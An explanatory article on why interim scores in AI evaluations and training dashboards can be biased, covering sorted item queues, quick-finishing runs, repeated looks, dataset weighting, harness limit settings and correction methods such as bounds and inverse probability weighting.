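# Biased arrival order in AI evaluations and training dashboards: why early numbers mislead and how to make them trustworthy

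## What a partial score is meant to estimate

An AI evaluation tests what an AI model can do or how it behaves. The evaluator gives the model a set of items, which are questions or tasks, and a scorer turns each attempt into a number between 0 and 1. The scorer may be an automatic answer check, a person, or another model. A fixed set of items is called a benchmark, and the headline result is usually the mean of the item scores. Some items take the model a few seconds, while others involve an hour of work on a computer, so a full run can last long enough that people read its results before it ends.

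Inspect, an open-source evaluation framework from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), can score a run before it finishes. In an example from *Control Channel*, the part of Inspect's documentation that covers live runs, a run on the science benchmark GPQA Diamond has finished 12 of 40 items and has 3 more in progress. If the operator requests a score at that point, Inspect takes the final scores of the finished items, briefly pauses each running item at its next call to the model, scores the work so far, and computes the metrics from both sets of scores. The operator can also restrict the calculation to finished items. Neither calculation includes the 25 items that have not started. AISI labels the metrics interim because repetitions may be missing and a score for unfinished work describes only one moment of it.

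Partial scores often appear without anyone typing a command. The LessWrong post *extending inspect framework integrating weights and biases* describes software that streams Inspect's metrics into Weights & Biases, a service for tracking machine-learning experiments, so that a team can watch them on a shared dashboard.

Engineers follow training runs on the same kind of screen. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts training tasks, a scorer grades each complete attempt (a rollout), and the training program adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Each step adds a point to charts of measures such as average reward, share of tasks solved and rollout length. The model also changes from step to step, so each point estimates the performance of a model that the next update will replace.

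An interim number is any score computed from the results available before the run finishes. Whether it is good depends on what it is meant to estimate, which evaluators often don't specify.

### Two targets

The target is the quantity that the evaluation should measure. *evalci* (2026), a paper introducing a Python library for comparing evaluations, describes an evaluation as an experiment with a noisy result and criticizes the field for mostly reporting that result as if it were deterministic. This criticism applies to complete runs, and partial runs have additional noise.

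A partial score can estimate either the average score on the benchmark's fixed set of items or the expected score on a wider population of tasks from which those items are a sample. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls these "benchmark accuracy" and "generalized accuracy". The choice can change the result of a comparison, because two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, as NIST's summary, *New Report*, points out.

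In the 40-item run, for example, suppose the model would answer 30 items correctly, a benchmark score of 0.75, and 12 results have come back in random order. The standard error, roughly the typical distance between an estimate and its target, is about 0.11 if the target is the mean over these 40 items and about 0.125 if the target is a success rate of 0.75 on a wider population. Once all 40 results are in, the standard error is zero for the fixed benchmark, because every item has been scored, but still about 0.07 for the population.

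That wider population is usually imaginary. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from an infinite, unseen "super-population", which lets an evaluator use ordinary sampling theory to study the skill the questions test. *L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for language teaching, makes the same assumption about its 1,000 tasks. The assumption is convenient, but most benchmarks don't strictly meet it, because people wrote or collected the questions instead of sampling them at random from a larger set.

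The arithmetic above treated each item's score as settled, but a model may answer the same question correctly on Monday and wrongly on Tuesday. Miller handles this by writing an item's score as s = x + ε, where x is the model's average score on that item over many attempts and ε is the luck of one attempt. For a mean over n independently drawn items, the variance (the square of the standard error) is

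(Var(x) + E[σ²]) / n,

where Var(x) is the spread of the x values between items and E[σ²] is the average variance of repeated attempts at one item. Running every item several times shrinks the part that comes from luck. It does nothing about Var(x). That spread is real uncertainty for a claim about the population, and it is no uncertainty at all for a claim about a fixed benchmark that has run to the end. This is why, as NIST notes, the usual standard error gives intervals that are too wide when benchmark accuracy is the target.

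### Bias, sampling error and random order

If we ran the same evaluation many times and read the interim number at the same point each time, the bias would be the average of those readings minus the target. The sampling error would be the scatter of the readings around their average.

As more results arrive, the scatter shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of their number, but the bias does not shrink if they come from the same skewed stream. *Renewal Bias in Parallel Simulations of Absorbing Processes* (Reia and Fontanari, 2026) gives an example from outside AI, using simulations that run on many processors until each reaches an end state. Adding processors at a fixed time limit reduced the fluctuations but left the bias unchanged. An ordinary error bar reflects only the scatter, so a biased interim number can have a narrow interval that makes it look reliable.

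An evaluator can easily remove the bias on a fixed benchmark by putting the items in random order, drawn uniformly from all permutations before anyone sees a result.

Suppose a benchmark has four items, and the model gets two right (C) and two wrong (W), so the target is 0.5. If the items arrive in random order, six sequences of results are equally likely: CCWW, CWCW, CWWC, WCCW, WCWC and WWCC. After two items, the running mean is 1 in CCWW, 0 in WWCC, and 0.5 in the other four. These six running means average 0.5, which equals the target.

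When N items are in random order, each item has probability 1/N of landing in any given position, so the expected score at every position is the benchmark mean. The average score over a prefix of the run (its first n results, for any n chosen in advance) therefore has the same expected value. This holds for any set of items, even if they vary widely in difficulty, are near-duplicates of each other, or are mostly useless.

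In *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement*, Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2021) also treat the items as fixed numbers and only the order of observation as random. They give the example of an urn of 1,000 balls, 650 green and 350 red. In their example run, 61 balls were enough to conclude with 95% confidence that most of the balls in the urn were green.

A partial score from a random order is representative only on average, so any single order can still mislead. In the toy benchmark, one random order in six is CCWW, and a reader who stops halfway through it sees a perfect score. The average is also taken over all possible orders, before any results exist. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas note that the running average is unbiased overall but biased conditionally on the results already in. If the first answer in the toy benchmark is correct, only one of the three remaining items is a success,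 so the expected mean after two items is (1 + 1/3)/2, or two thirds, while the full score is one half. This bias matters for anyone who decides when to stop by looking at the results.

The same calculation shows that results from a shuffled benchmark are not independent, because a correct first answer lowers the chance of a correct second answer from 1/2 to 1/3. They are exchangeable, which means that their joint distribution stays the same when they are reordered. Vovk (2020), in *Testing randomness*, distinguishes exchangeability from the stronger hypothesis that observations are independent and come from one distribution. Observations that satisfy the stronger hypothesis are always exchangeable, but the toy benchmark shows that exchangeable observations need not be independent.

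Early results can represent later ones when the results are exchangeable, meaning that a result's position in the order carries no information about its score. The first 12 results are then as good a guide to the whole as any other 12. But if the easy items come first, the early results mainly show how the model does on easy items.

Even after shuffling, an evaluator who wants to generalize from the benchmark to the wider population still needs the assumption about where the items came from. Related items make that assumption less plausible. The reading-comprehension benchmark DROP asks several questions about each passage, and a model that misreads the passage may miss them all. When Miller accounted for this grouping in DROP results from Anthropic's models, the standard error was about three times the naive one. Every prefix of a shuffled DROP run still gives an unbiased estimate of the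 full DROP score, but the benchmark carries much less information about reading comprehension in general than 9,622 independent questions would.

Evaluators who compare several models must also choose whether to give every model the items in the same order. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026), a paper on leaderboards that people consult while the evaluation is still running, uses a single random order for every model. At any moment, all the models have then been scored on the same items, so no model can lead because it got easier items early.

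### Unrepresentative arrival and repeated looks

People tend to say "the early numbers were misleading" about two separate errors. Results can be unrepresentative because of when they arrive, or someone can check representative results repeatedly and stop when they look favorable. The four-item benchmark can produce either error without the other.

An example of unrepresentative arrival is a queue that runs from easy to hard, so that the sequence is always CCWW. The evaluator plans one look after two items and reads a score of 1.0 against a target of 0.5. (A look is one inspection of interim results that could lead to a decision.) There was no peeking and no choice about when to stop, and repeating the exercise would give 1.0 every time.

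Repeated looks can mislead even when the items are properly shuffled. The evaluator now checks the running mean after every item and stops as soon as it exceeds 0.5, to announce that the model gets more than half the benchmark right. This is false, since the model gets exactly half right. Three of the six sequences trigger the announcement after the first item and WCCW triggers it after the third, so the evaluator makes it in four cases out of six. A single look planned in advance would have supported it in at most three. The reported scores average about 0.78, counting 0.5 for the two sequences that run to the end. Although the score on any prefix of fixed length is unbiased, the reported score is biased upward because the stopping rule (the rule, stated or not, that decides when data collection ends) selects prefixes with high scores.

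Khosravi and Huo found the same thing at a realistic scale. They simulated six equally accurate models on independent items, so arrival order could not bias the scores. Standard ranking methods kept to their stated error rate when results were checked once, at a planned point, but exceeded it many times over when results were checked 200 times.

The remedies do not substitute for each other. Shuffling the queue does not protect against an evaluator who stops as soon as the score looks good. Anytime-valid statistical methods do, because their error guarantee holds at every look at once and so under any stopping rule. But they do not protect against a sorted queue. On a fixed benchmark, the guarantee that Khosravi and Huo prove requires the items to come in random order, so it does not apply to a dataset left sorted by difficulty.

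### Where a non-random order comes from

The arrival order is the order in which scored results become visible to the person reading them. It can stop being random at several points between the dataset file and the screen, including some that come after the shuffle:

1. The queue order, in which items start, may follow a file that somebody sorted by subject, source or difficulty, which is why AISI's *Optimal stopping*, an introduction to a tool that ends evaluations early, makes randomised task order its main practical requirement.
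2. Completion times differ, so when many items run at once the quick ones come back first, and if speed goes with success or failure the finished items over-represent the faster outcome, as Reia and Fontanari showed for their simulations.
3. Evaluators select items deliberately in the light of earlier scores, for instance with the feature that AISI's *Early Stopping* describes, which can skip items unlikely to add information and concentrate on those near the limit of the model's ability.
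4. Red-teamers, whose job according to GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* is to probe adversarial or malicious use, search for failures, so what they report first depends on where they chose to look.
5. Scoring and reporting take time of their own, and a finished item stays out of the interim number while a slow grader works on it or a log buffer holds it back, just as an item that crashed stays out while it waits at the back of the queue for another try.

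## When the items are queued in a meaningful order

If the queue follows a file sorted by difficulty or subject, simple arithmetic gives the size of the resulting error.

### The size of the error

Suppose a benchmark has N items and the first n have scores. Let s be the mean of the scores seen so far, u the mean score the model would get on the unseen items, and q = 1 − n/N the unseen fraction. The full score m is the average of s and u, weighted by the number of items behind each:

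m = (1 − q)s + qu

Subtracting m from s gives the error of the interim number:

s − m = q(s − u)

The error in the interim average is the fraction of items not yet seen times the gap between the average scores of the seen and unseen items. This holds for any order and any set of scores. The number of results matters only as a share of the total, so after 10,000 results out of 100,000, the error is still nine tenths of the gap.

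Take a benchmark of 1,000 items in which the model gets 90% of the first 400 right and 50% of the remaining 600. The full score is 66%. If the correct answers are spread evenly within each block, a reader who follows the run sees this:

| Items scored | Running score | Mean of unseen items | Error (points) | Standard error if shuffled (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90.0% | 63.3% | +24.0 | 4.5 |
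| 400 | 90.0% | 50.0% | +24.0 | 1.8 |
| 600 | 76.7% | 50.0% | +10.7 | 1.2 |
| 800 | 70.0% | 50.0% | +4.0 | 0.7 |
| 1,000 | 66.0% | – | 0 | 0 |

The running score stays at 90% for the first 400 items, so it looks settled. The falling unseen fraction should shrink the error, but the unseen pool also loses its easy items, which widens the gap between seen and unseen scores and exactly cancels the reduction. The usual error bar adds to the false confidence because 400 results at 90% have a standard error of 1.5 points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 87% to 93% for a benchmark whose score is 66%.

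The last column of the table shows how far a shuffled run would typically be from the full score. For a sample drawn without replacement, the standard error is

√[(1 − n/N) × S²/n],

where S² is the variance of all N item scores, computed with N − 1 in the denominator. The factor 1 − n/N brings the standard error down to zero as the last items come in. Here S² is about 0.225, so after 400 items the standard error is about 1.8 points. The sorted queue's error at that point is 13 times as large.

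Reversing the queue so that the hard block comes first makes the early score too low instead of too high. After 400 items, the score is 50%, an error of 16 points.

The identity also gives a guaranteed range for the full score, because the unseen mean must lie between 0 and 1. After 400 items at 90%, the full score can be anywhere from 36% to 96%. That range is too wide to be useful, but it narrows as the run nears its end. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs and collects benchmark results, OpenAI evaluated its models o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, because of trouble with infrastructure. The unseen fraction is 4.6%, so a model that solved 70% of the 477 would have a full score between 66.8% and 71.4%. Problems that are hard to run may well be unusual, and this range allows for that, but it is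 wide enough to cover the gap between two closely matched models.

### Comparing two models on the same items

An early comparison can favor the wrong model even when both models have answered the same questions. People often trust these comparisons even when they accept that the early scores are off. Suppose model A gets 95% of the easy block and 45% of the hard block, while model B gets 85% and 55%. After 400 items, A leads by 10 points. On the full benchmark, B leads by 2 points, 67% to 65%.

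The identity also applies to differences between scores. A's lead is +10 points on the seen items and −10 on the unseen ones, and the unseen fraction is 0.6, so the error in the lead is 0.6 × 20 = 12 points. Giving both models the same items removes the error they share because the first block is generally easier, but not the error that comes from A being relatively better at easy items.

The early lead would match the final one if A's advantage over B, in points, were the same in both blocks. Statisticians call this having no interaction between model and block, meaning that moving to the hard block lowers both models' scores by the same amount. Even if the size of A's lead varies, A is ahead overall as long as it is ahead in every block, though the early margin may differ from the final one.

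The stronger condition is hard to meet when scores are near the top of the scale. If B gets 90% of the easy items, A can lead there by at most 10 points, however much better it is. Suppose A's odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) are twice B's on every block. If B scores 90% on the easy block and 50% on the hard one, A scores about 95% and 67%. A's lead then grows from about 5 points early on to about 12 at the end, even though its odds advantage is constant.

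*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) describes any benchmark as a weighting over levels of difficulty, and changing the weighting can change the conclusion about the same two models. The first part of a sorted queue is in effect a shorter benchmark with its own weighting. The paper also points out that a benchmark with few or no questions at some level of difficulty may barely register real progress there. A team that compares successive versions of a model on the first few hundred easy items could therefore miss an improvement confined to hard ones.

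The paper measures the mismatch with the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance items would have to move along the difficulty scale to turn one mix of items into the other. An evaluator who has difficulty ratings from earlier models can compute this distance for any planned cut-off before running the new model. A large distance is a warning, though it doesn't show how a particular model will do on the missing items.

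Correcting the early score with an older model's results can mislead. Suppose the team has already run A on every item, and its score fell from 95% after 400 items to 65% at the end. Subtracting the same 30 points from B's early 85% gives a forecast of 55%, but B finishes at 67%. The forecast is 12 points too low, the same size of error as in the early comparison, because both are accurate only if the two models lose the same amount on the hard block.

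The ranking method of Khosravi and Huo also fails here because it relies on a random order. Given these two blocks in file order, with its default settings and a 5% error level, it would wrongly certify A as the better model by item 400. Later items could not reverse that result, because the method's certifications are permanent.

### Scores that average over datasets

Many benchmarks combine several datasets and report the mean of the dataset means. Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, use this score for a collection of six tests of vision-language models, which answer questions about images. For K datasets with mean scores d₁ to d_K, the score is

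(d₁ + d₂ + … + d_K) / K.

Every dataset counts equally toward the overall score, whatever its size. The six in the study range from HallusionBench, with 951 items, to MMBench, with 7,299, so one answer in HallusionBench moves the score almost eight times as much as one answer in MMBench.

This makes the progress bar a poor guide to how much of the score is known. The two largest datasets, MMBench and AI2D, hold about 70% of the items but only a third of the weight. If they run first, the evaluation can be about 70% complete while two thirds of the score is still unknown. If the four small datasets run first, two thirds of the score is known after about 30% of the items.

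Suppose a model gets 80% on each of the two large datasets and 50% on each of the four small ones, so its final score is 60%. If the dashboard averages the datasets that have finished, it shows 80% after the first, then 80%, 70%, 65%, 62% and finally 60%. The ten-point fall when the third dataset finishes comes entirely from the change in weights, as each of the first two goes from half the score to a third. The prefix identity also holds with datasets in place of items, so after two of the six have finished, the error is 4/6 × (80 − 50) = 20 points.

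Pooling all the items into one running mean causes a different problem, because it gives MMBench 49% of the weight instead of 17%. In this example, the pooled mean would finish at about 71%. It estimates a different quantity from the published score, so it would still be wrong after the last item.

The evaluator can avoid both problems by shuffling all the items into a single queue, averaging the results so far within each dataset, and then averaging those means with equal weight. The resulting score is unbiased once every dataset has at least one result. It can still be noisy, because a small dataset has few early results but counts as much as a large one. Of the first 1,000 items from the six datasets, about 64 would come from HallusionBench. Drawing a set number of items from each dataset in every batch, a form of stratified block, gives the evaluator more control over this noise.

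Small datasets also limit how precisely a complete run can estimate performance on a wider population of tasks. In Arviv and colleagues' experiments, the confidence interval was 2.9 points wide after 8,000 examples and still 2.7 points wide after all 14,400. They attribute much of this uncertainty to small datasets with variable scores, and recommend enlarging those first.

### How benchmarks and harnesses order their items

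Dataset builders tend to store items in whatever order was convenient for collecting them. For example, the published SWE-bench Verified file is sorted by software project name, from astropy to sympy. Its first 50 problems come from two of the twelve projects, astropy and Django. A model that knows Django well will look better on those 50 than on the whole set.

Subject order is just as common. lm-evaluation-harness is a widely used open-source harness, or program for running benchmarks. Its *CLI Reference* lists MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, as a group of 57 subtasks, one for each subject. The code in its *Entry Points* builds the list of requests to the model one subtask at a time, so the list is sorted by subject.

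Items can end up queued by difficulty without anyone planning it. For example, the competition problems in the MATH dataset have difficulty labels from 1 to 5, so an evaluator who runs the levels as separate tasks in numerical order will run the easiest problems first and the hardest last.

lm-evaluation-harness computes its scores only after the model has answered every request, so it doesn't display a running score that could mislead anyone. Partial scores come instead from its "limit" option, which caps the number of items per task. The source code in lm-evaluation-harness' *Task Class* shows which items the user gets. The program counts through the stored dataset from the beginning and stops at the limit, with no shuffling at that step. The harness also sets several random seeds by default, which might suggest that it draws the items at random, but this step makes no use of them.

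A limit below 1 works as a fraction, so 0.1 selects the first tenth of each task. A whole number selects that many questions from each task, so a limit of 10 reduces MMLU to 570 questions, the first ten in each subject's file. This covers every subject, which is better than taking the first 570 questions of one long file, but a subject with 1,500 questions now counts no more than a subject with 100. If the full score weights subjects by size, the limited score estimates a different average, and it does so from a non-random sample.

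lm-evaluation-harness' *Common Pitfalls and Troubleshooting* warns that results with a limit are not comparable to full evaluations and that nobody should report them as benchmark scores. But the output looks much like that of a full run, with a score and a standard error for each task. Readers can check for a limit in the configuration that the harness stores with the results.

Other tools work in a similar way. The *User Guide* for lmms-eval, a harness for models that handle images and other media, describes the limit as the first X documents, or the first X% of documents, in each task.

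In Inspect, AISI's framework, the limit can be a maximum, such as 10, or a range, such as 10-20. UK AISI's *inspect eval*, the reference page for the command that starts a run, lists a separate option, off by default, for shuffling samples (Inspect's word for items). A user who sets only a limit of 10 therefore gets the first ten items in the order the task loaded them.

The tutorial in UK AISI's *Inspect* documentation shows how easily this happens. It loads the commonsense benchmark HellaSwag without shuffling and limits the run to 50 questions "for development purposes". It does the same with 100 problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. The GSM8K code uses a fixed seed to shuffle the worked examples it gives the model as a guide, but leaves the test questions in file order. File order is fine for checking that the code runs, but it becomes a problem if somebody uses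 the score to judge the model.

Agreement between teams doesn't rule out this bias, because teams that run the same benchmark with the same limit test their models on the same items. Their scores will tend to match even if those items are much easier than the rest. Repeating the run with a new sampling seed doesn't reveal the bias either, because the items stay the same.

Both frameworks offer a remedy. In Inspect, the user can turn on shuffling and supply a seed to make the random order reproducible. The functions in UK AISI's *inspect ai.dataset* have their own shuffle and limit settings, so it's worth checking whether the task's author has already used them. If the author kept only the first 200 records of a sorted file, shuffling those 200 at run time cannot bring back the others. In lm-evaluation-harness, the user can draw item numbers at random and pass them to the "samples" option,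 which replaces the limit. The program will still process the chosen items in file order, but this doesn't bias the score because the program calculates it at the end.

### A measured comparison of partial and full scores

Partial scores can come close to full ones. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, tested AISI's early-stopping tool, optstop, in nine evaluations by comparing the score at the stopping point with the score from the whole run. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average difference was 0.006 and the largest was 0.022, even though one run used only 54 of its 2,000 planned trials.

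These differences combine ordinary sampling error with any effect of item order, and they are little evidence of how misleading a sorted queue can be. Each evaluation had at most 200 items, and the MATH evaluation used only Level 5 problems, so it could not run from the easiest level to the hardest. Pilditch recommends turning on Inspect's shuffling unless the evaluator can guarantee that the order is unrelated to difficulty.

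An evaluator with item-level results from any complete run can measure the order effect by comparing the score on the first n items in file order with the scores on the first n items in each of several thousand random orders. If the file-order score lies far outside the range of the others, the file order is related to item difficulty for that model. A score inside the range is weaker evidence that the order doesn't matter, since another model may find different items hard. The comparison needs no new model calls, and the evaluator can repeat it for every n at which people are likely to look.

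## When quick results come back first

Shuffling the queue randomizes the order in which items start, but quick items still tend to finish first. An agent may solve one task in two minutes and work on another for hours. If completion time is correlated with success or failure, the interim number will be biased even when the queue is shuffled.

Runs that are still unfinished when the evaluator checks the results are called censored. The evaluator knows how long each one has lasted so far, but not how it will end. A dashboard that averages only finished runs can mislead unless a run's outcome is unrelated to how long it takes.

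### The size of the bias

Reia and Fontanari study this problem with a model in which every run has one of two outcomes, and the outcome determines how long the run takes on average. In their main example, the faster outcome has a probability of 25% and the slower one takes five times as long. As an equivalent agent test, suppose an evaluator starts 1,000 tasks together. The agent would solve 250 of them, with successes taking 10 minutes on average and failures taking 50.

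The durations in the model follow exponential distributions, so a run's chance of finishing in the next minute does not depend on how long it has been going. After t minutes, the share of successes that have finished is 1 − e^(−t/10), and the share of failures is 1 − e^(−t/50). At 40 minutes these shares are 98.2% and 55.1%, so about 245 of the 250 successes have finished, but only 413 of the 750 failures. The dashboard shows 245 successes in 658 finished runs, or 37%.

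This calculation is an application of Bayes' rule. If b is the true success rate, and F₁(t) and F₀(t) are the shares of successes and failures that finish within t minutes, the success rate among finished runs is

p(t) = b F₁(t) / [b F₁(t) + (1 − b) F₀(t)].

The formula holds for any distribution of durations. It gives the true rate b only when F₁(t) and F₀(t) are equal, meaning that successes and failures are equally likely to have finished by time t.

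At the very start, hardly any runs have finished, but the few that have are mostly successes. For small t, 1 − e^(−t/τ) is close to t/τ, where τ is the average duration. The t then cancels from the top and bottom of the formula, leaving

(0.25/10) / (0.25/10 + 0.75/50) = 0.625.

If the speeds are reversed, so that failures average 10 minutes and successes 50, the same calculation gives 6.25%. The true success rate is 25% in both cases.

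| Minutes since start | Finished runs, quick successes | Success rate, quick successes | Success rate, quick failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just after the start | – | 62.5% | 6.25% |
| 10 | 294 | 53.8% | 8.7% |
| 40 | 658 | 37.3% | 15.8% |
| 80 | 848 | 29.5% | 21.0% |
| 200 | 986 | 25.3% | 24.7% |

The tasks are in random order and the agent doesn't change, so the drift in the third column doesn't mean the model struggles later in the benchmark, though it could easily look that way. The identity from the sorted queue explains the error here too. At 40 minutes, 34% of the runs are missing and only about 1.3% of those will succeed, so the error is 0.34 × (37.3 − 1.3), or about 12 points.

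Exponential durations are a convenient approximation, because real agents need some minimum time to do anything. If the quickest success comes before the quickest failure, the dashboard will start at a 100% success rate.

### Why more parallel runs do not help

With 10,000 tasks instead of 1,000, about 6,580 runs would have finished by 40 minutes, and an ordinary 95% confidence interval would be 36% to 38%, even though the true rate is still 25%.

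Most evaluations don't start everything at once. They have a limited number of slots, and each slot takes the next task when it becomes free. Reia and Fontanari call this continuous sampling and compare it with First-Trajectory Filtering, which counts only the first run in each slot. With the agent's numbers, their formulas give these success rates among the runs that count:

| Minutes since start | Every finished run | First run in each slot |
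|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40.2% | 37.3% |
| 80 | 33.6% | 29.5% |
| 200 | 28.6% | 25.3% |

Continuous sampling has the larger bias because each slot always has one unfinished run, which is usually a slow one. In this example, failures take up 37.5 of every 40 minutes of running time, so in the long run only 6.25% of the runs in progress at any moment will succeed, compared with 25% of all runs. Leaving out the unfinished run gives each slot's finished runs an average surplus of 0.25 − 0.0625 = 0.1875 successes. When slots have finished an average of k runs each, the measured success rate is therefore too high by about 0.1875/k.

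Adding slots leaves the bias unchanged, because each new slot adds an unfinished run along with its finished ones. Running the slots for longer reduces the bias, because the same surplus of quick results is spread over more results. Getting the bias below one point takes more than 12 hours with continuous sampling, but about two and a half hours if only each slot's first run counts.

First-Trajectory Filtering throws away most of the results. In 20,000 simulated repetitions, it needed about 30 slots to be more accurate overall than continuous sampling when results were checked at 80 minutes, and about 120 slots when they were checked at 200 minutes. With fewer slots, the additional results from continuous sampling improved accuracy more than their bias reduced it.

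### Whether successes or failures are quicker

Failed runs usually take longer than successful ones on coding tasks. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) compared three agents on two versions of SWE-bench and found that failed runs had 12.6% to 82.5% more steps. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) found the same pattern for all 19 agents it examined on SWE-bench Verified, with gaps from 14% to 112%.

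These gaps are much smaller than the fivefold difference in the model, but they still bias early results. If an agent solves half its tasks, its failures take 50% longer than its successes on average, and durations are exponentially distributed, the early success rate will be 60%.

Failed runs can be long partly because agents keep working after they have gone wrong. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) examined 47 failed coding runs by restarting the agent from different points and checking how often it could still succeed. The most damaging step came a median of 28% of the way through the run.

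Other agents fail by giving up early. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), where agents handle long cases on behalf of patients, 744 of 1,053 incomplete runs ended because the agent declared itself finished before doing all the required work. Only 219 reached the action limit. *AM-Bench* (2026) gave agents tasks with missing information. When the goal was missing, 99.1% of the runs that cost less than the median failed to complete the task, compared with 82.1% of the costliest tenth. If the cheaper runs also finish sooner, the first results from such a test would be almost all failures.

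The direction of the bias can reverse within one benchmark. When *Beyond Resolution Rates* compared different agents on the same task, the successful ones averaged 44.0 steps and the unsuccessful ones 39.6. Failures look longer overall because hard tasks take more steps and more agents fail them. That overall pattern, whatever its cause, biases one agent's interim score across the whole benchmark. But a team that runs many agents on a single task may see too many failures among the first to finish.

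Step and token counts only roughly predict how long a run takes, so evaluators should compare the durations of successes and failures in their own logs. The same bias affects training systems that learn from whichever rollouts finish first, and red teams whose simpler findings are quicker to confirm.

### Using results in launch order

Researchers who run simulations on parallel computers met this problem before there were AI agents. In *Efficient Ranking and Selection in Parallel Computing Environments*, Ni, Henderson and colleagues (2015) distinguish between waiting for a fixed number of results and taking whatever results finish in a fixed time, a distinction they credit to Philip Heidelberger's 1988 work. They choose a fixed number, because the results available at a fixed time may not follow the right distribution. Their program labels each batch of simulations with its place in a predetermined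 order and uses the batches in that order, even if a later one finishes first.

An evaluator can do the same by planning to check the score when the first 100 tasks launched have all finished. If the queue was shuffled, these tasks are a random sample of the benchmark, so their average score is unbiased.

The drawback of launch order is that one slow task can hold up all the results behind it. In the agent example, with all tasks started together, the last of the first 100 in launch order finishes after about four hours on average. The first 100 results to come back would arrive in under three minutes and show a success rate of about 60%. The whole benchmark takes about six hours, so launch order gives an unbiased early estimate only about two hours before the full run ends.

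The bias returns if the evaluator checks the results at a set time. Suppose they check at 40 minutes and average the results from the front of the queue up to the first unfinished run. They will have fewer than two results on average, and when they have any, the expected success rate is again 37%, because those runs all finished within 40 minutes. The evaluator needs to fix the number of results in advance or use a confidence interval that stays valid at every check.

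Evaluators can also use launch order to end an evaluation early, by starting no new items and letting those in progress finish. AISI's Inspect does this with its "drain" command, so the final score includes the slow runs. Its "cancel" command interrupts runs in progress by default, so the score includes only those that were quick enough to finish. Draining takes as long as the slowest run in progress, and it does not protect against an evaluator who chose when to stop because the score looked good.

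### Putting a deadline into the target

The evaluator can avoid waiting for slow runs by changing the target from "solves the task" to "solves the task within 40 minutes". In the example, the true success rate under this target is 24.5%. If all runs start together, every run has a known result at 40 minutes, because any run still going counts as a failure.

When runs start at different times, each should enter the average only 40 minutes after it starts, even if it finishes in five. Otherwise quick successes count immediately, while slow runs don't count until their 40 minutes are up.

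Timeouts can make this mistake serious. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that more than half of the failed trials on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out through a command line, had run out of time. Suppose all runs start together with the same time limit for every task, and 60% succeed, 20% fail before the limit and 20% time out. Just before the limit, the success rate among finished runs is 75%. It drops to 60% once the timed-out runs are counted.

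If a benchmark grades the state of the computer when the agent stops, evaluators shouldn't automatically score a timeout as zero. On Terminal-Bench, 11.8% of graded timeouts passed, because the agent had already done what the test required.

When an evaluation has a deadline, its score also measures speed. Buchanan and colleagues compared two harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools. At the standard time limits, OpenAI's GPT 5.4 scored about 20 points higher with the Codex harness than with Terminus-2. When they extended the limits to 32 times the original, most of the gap disappeared. For the smaller GPT 5.4 mini, the gap fell from 30 points to 5. The original gaps came mostly from Terminus-2 being slower, so they would have misled a reader who took the scores as a measure of what the agents could do.

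A deadline in minutes also makes the score depend on how busy the servers are. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that pass rates seemed to vary with the time of day, probably because response times changed, though the company had not formally measured the effect. A limit on steps or tokens avoids this problem, but then the evaluator can't know in advance when all the runs will finish.

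### Bounds that allow for every unfinished run

Evaluators who want to keep the original target can calculate the same guaranteed range as for a sorted queue, treating pending runs as the unseen items. At 40 minutes, the example has 245 successes, 413 failures and 342 pending runs. The final score must therefore lie between 24.5% (245/1,000), if all the pending runs fail, and 58.7% (587/1,000), if they all succeed.

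The range requires no assumption about how long runs take, but it is always as wide as the share of runs still pending. It narrows to 25.0–40.1% at 80 minutes and 25.0–26.4% at 200 minutes.

Even a wide range is enough to make some decisions. A team that wants to know whether the agent solves at least 60% of the benchmark can stop at 40 minutes, because the agent can no longer reach 60%. Similarly, model A is certain to finish ahead of model B once A's lowest possible score is above B's highest possible score.

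In this example, the true score is close to the bottom of the range, but an evaluator can't count on that. If the failed runs finish first, the range at 40 minutes is 13.8–26.4%, and the true score of 25% is near the top. This also limits Inspect's option to score running items on their work so far. If unfinished work usually fails the test, the option gives a score near the bottom of the range, which would be about right in the first case and 11 points too low in the second.

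The same bounds are useful after a run ends with some answers missing. In *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026), a study of how models reason about preferences, a length limit cut off 185 of 8,640 answers from one model. Counting them all as wrong and then all as right gave an accuracy range 2.14 percentage points wide. The range was 3.33 points for a stricter measure that scored pairs of tasks together, because one missing answer can decide the result for a whole pair.

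These bounds account only for the missing results. To draw conclusions about a wider population of tasks, the evaluator also has to add sampling error.

### Weighting the finished runs

Weighting the finished runs can give a single estimate instead of a range, but it requires information from outside the scores. Inverse probability weighting gives each finished run a weight of one divided by its probability of having finished by now. At 40 minutes, a success had a 98.2% chance of having finished and a failure had a 55.1% chance, so their weights are 1.02 and 1.82. The 245 successes then count as 250 and the 413 failures as 750, which brings the estimate back to 25%.

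The correction works so well here because the example supplies the average durations. An evaluator who thought failures took 30 minutes on average, instead of 50, would get 31%. One who thought they took 100 minutes would get 17%. Adding up the weights provides a partial check, since they should total about 1,000, the number of runs launched. These two wrong guesses give totals of about 811 and 1,503. But the total can be right even when the evaluator is wrong about which outcome the missing runs will have.

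As Reia and Fontanari explain, results from the first 40 minutes contain no information about how the remaining runs will divide between successes and failures, unless the evaluator assumes a particular shape for the distribution of durations. Two agents could have identical records up to that point, and then one could fail all 342 pending tasks while the other solved 100 of them. Standard methods from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with unfinished waiting times, can estimate how many successes arrive within the observed period but not how many arrive after it.

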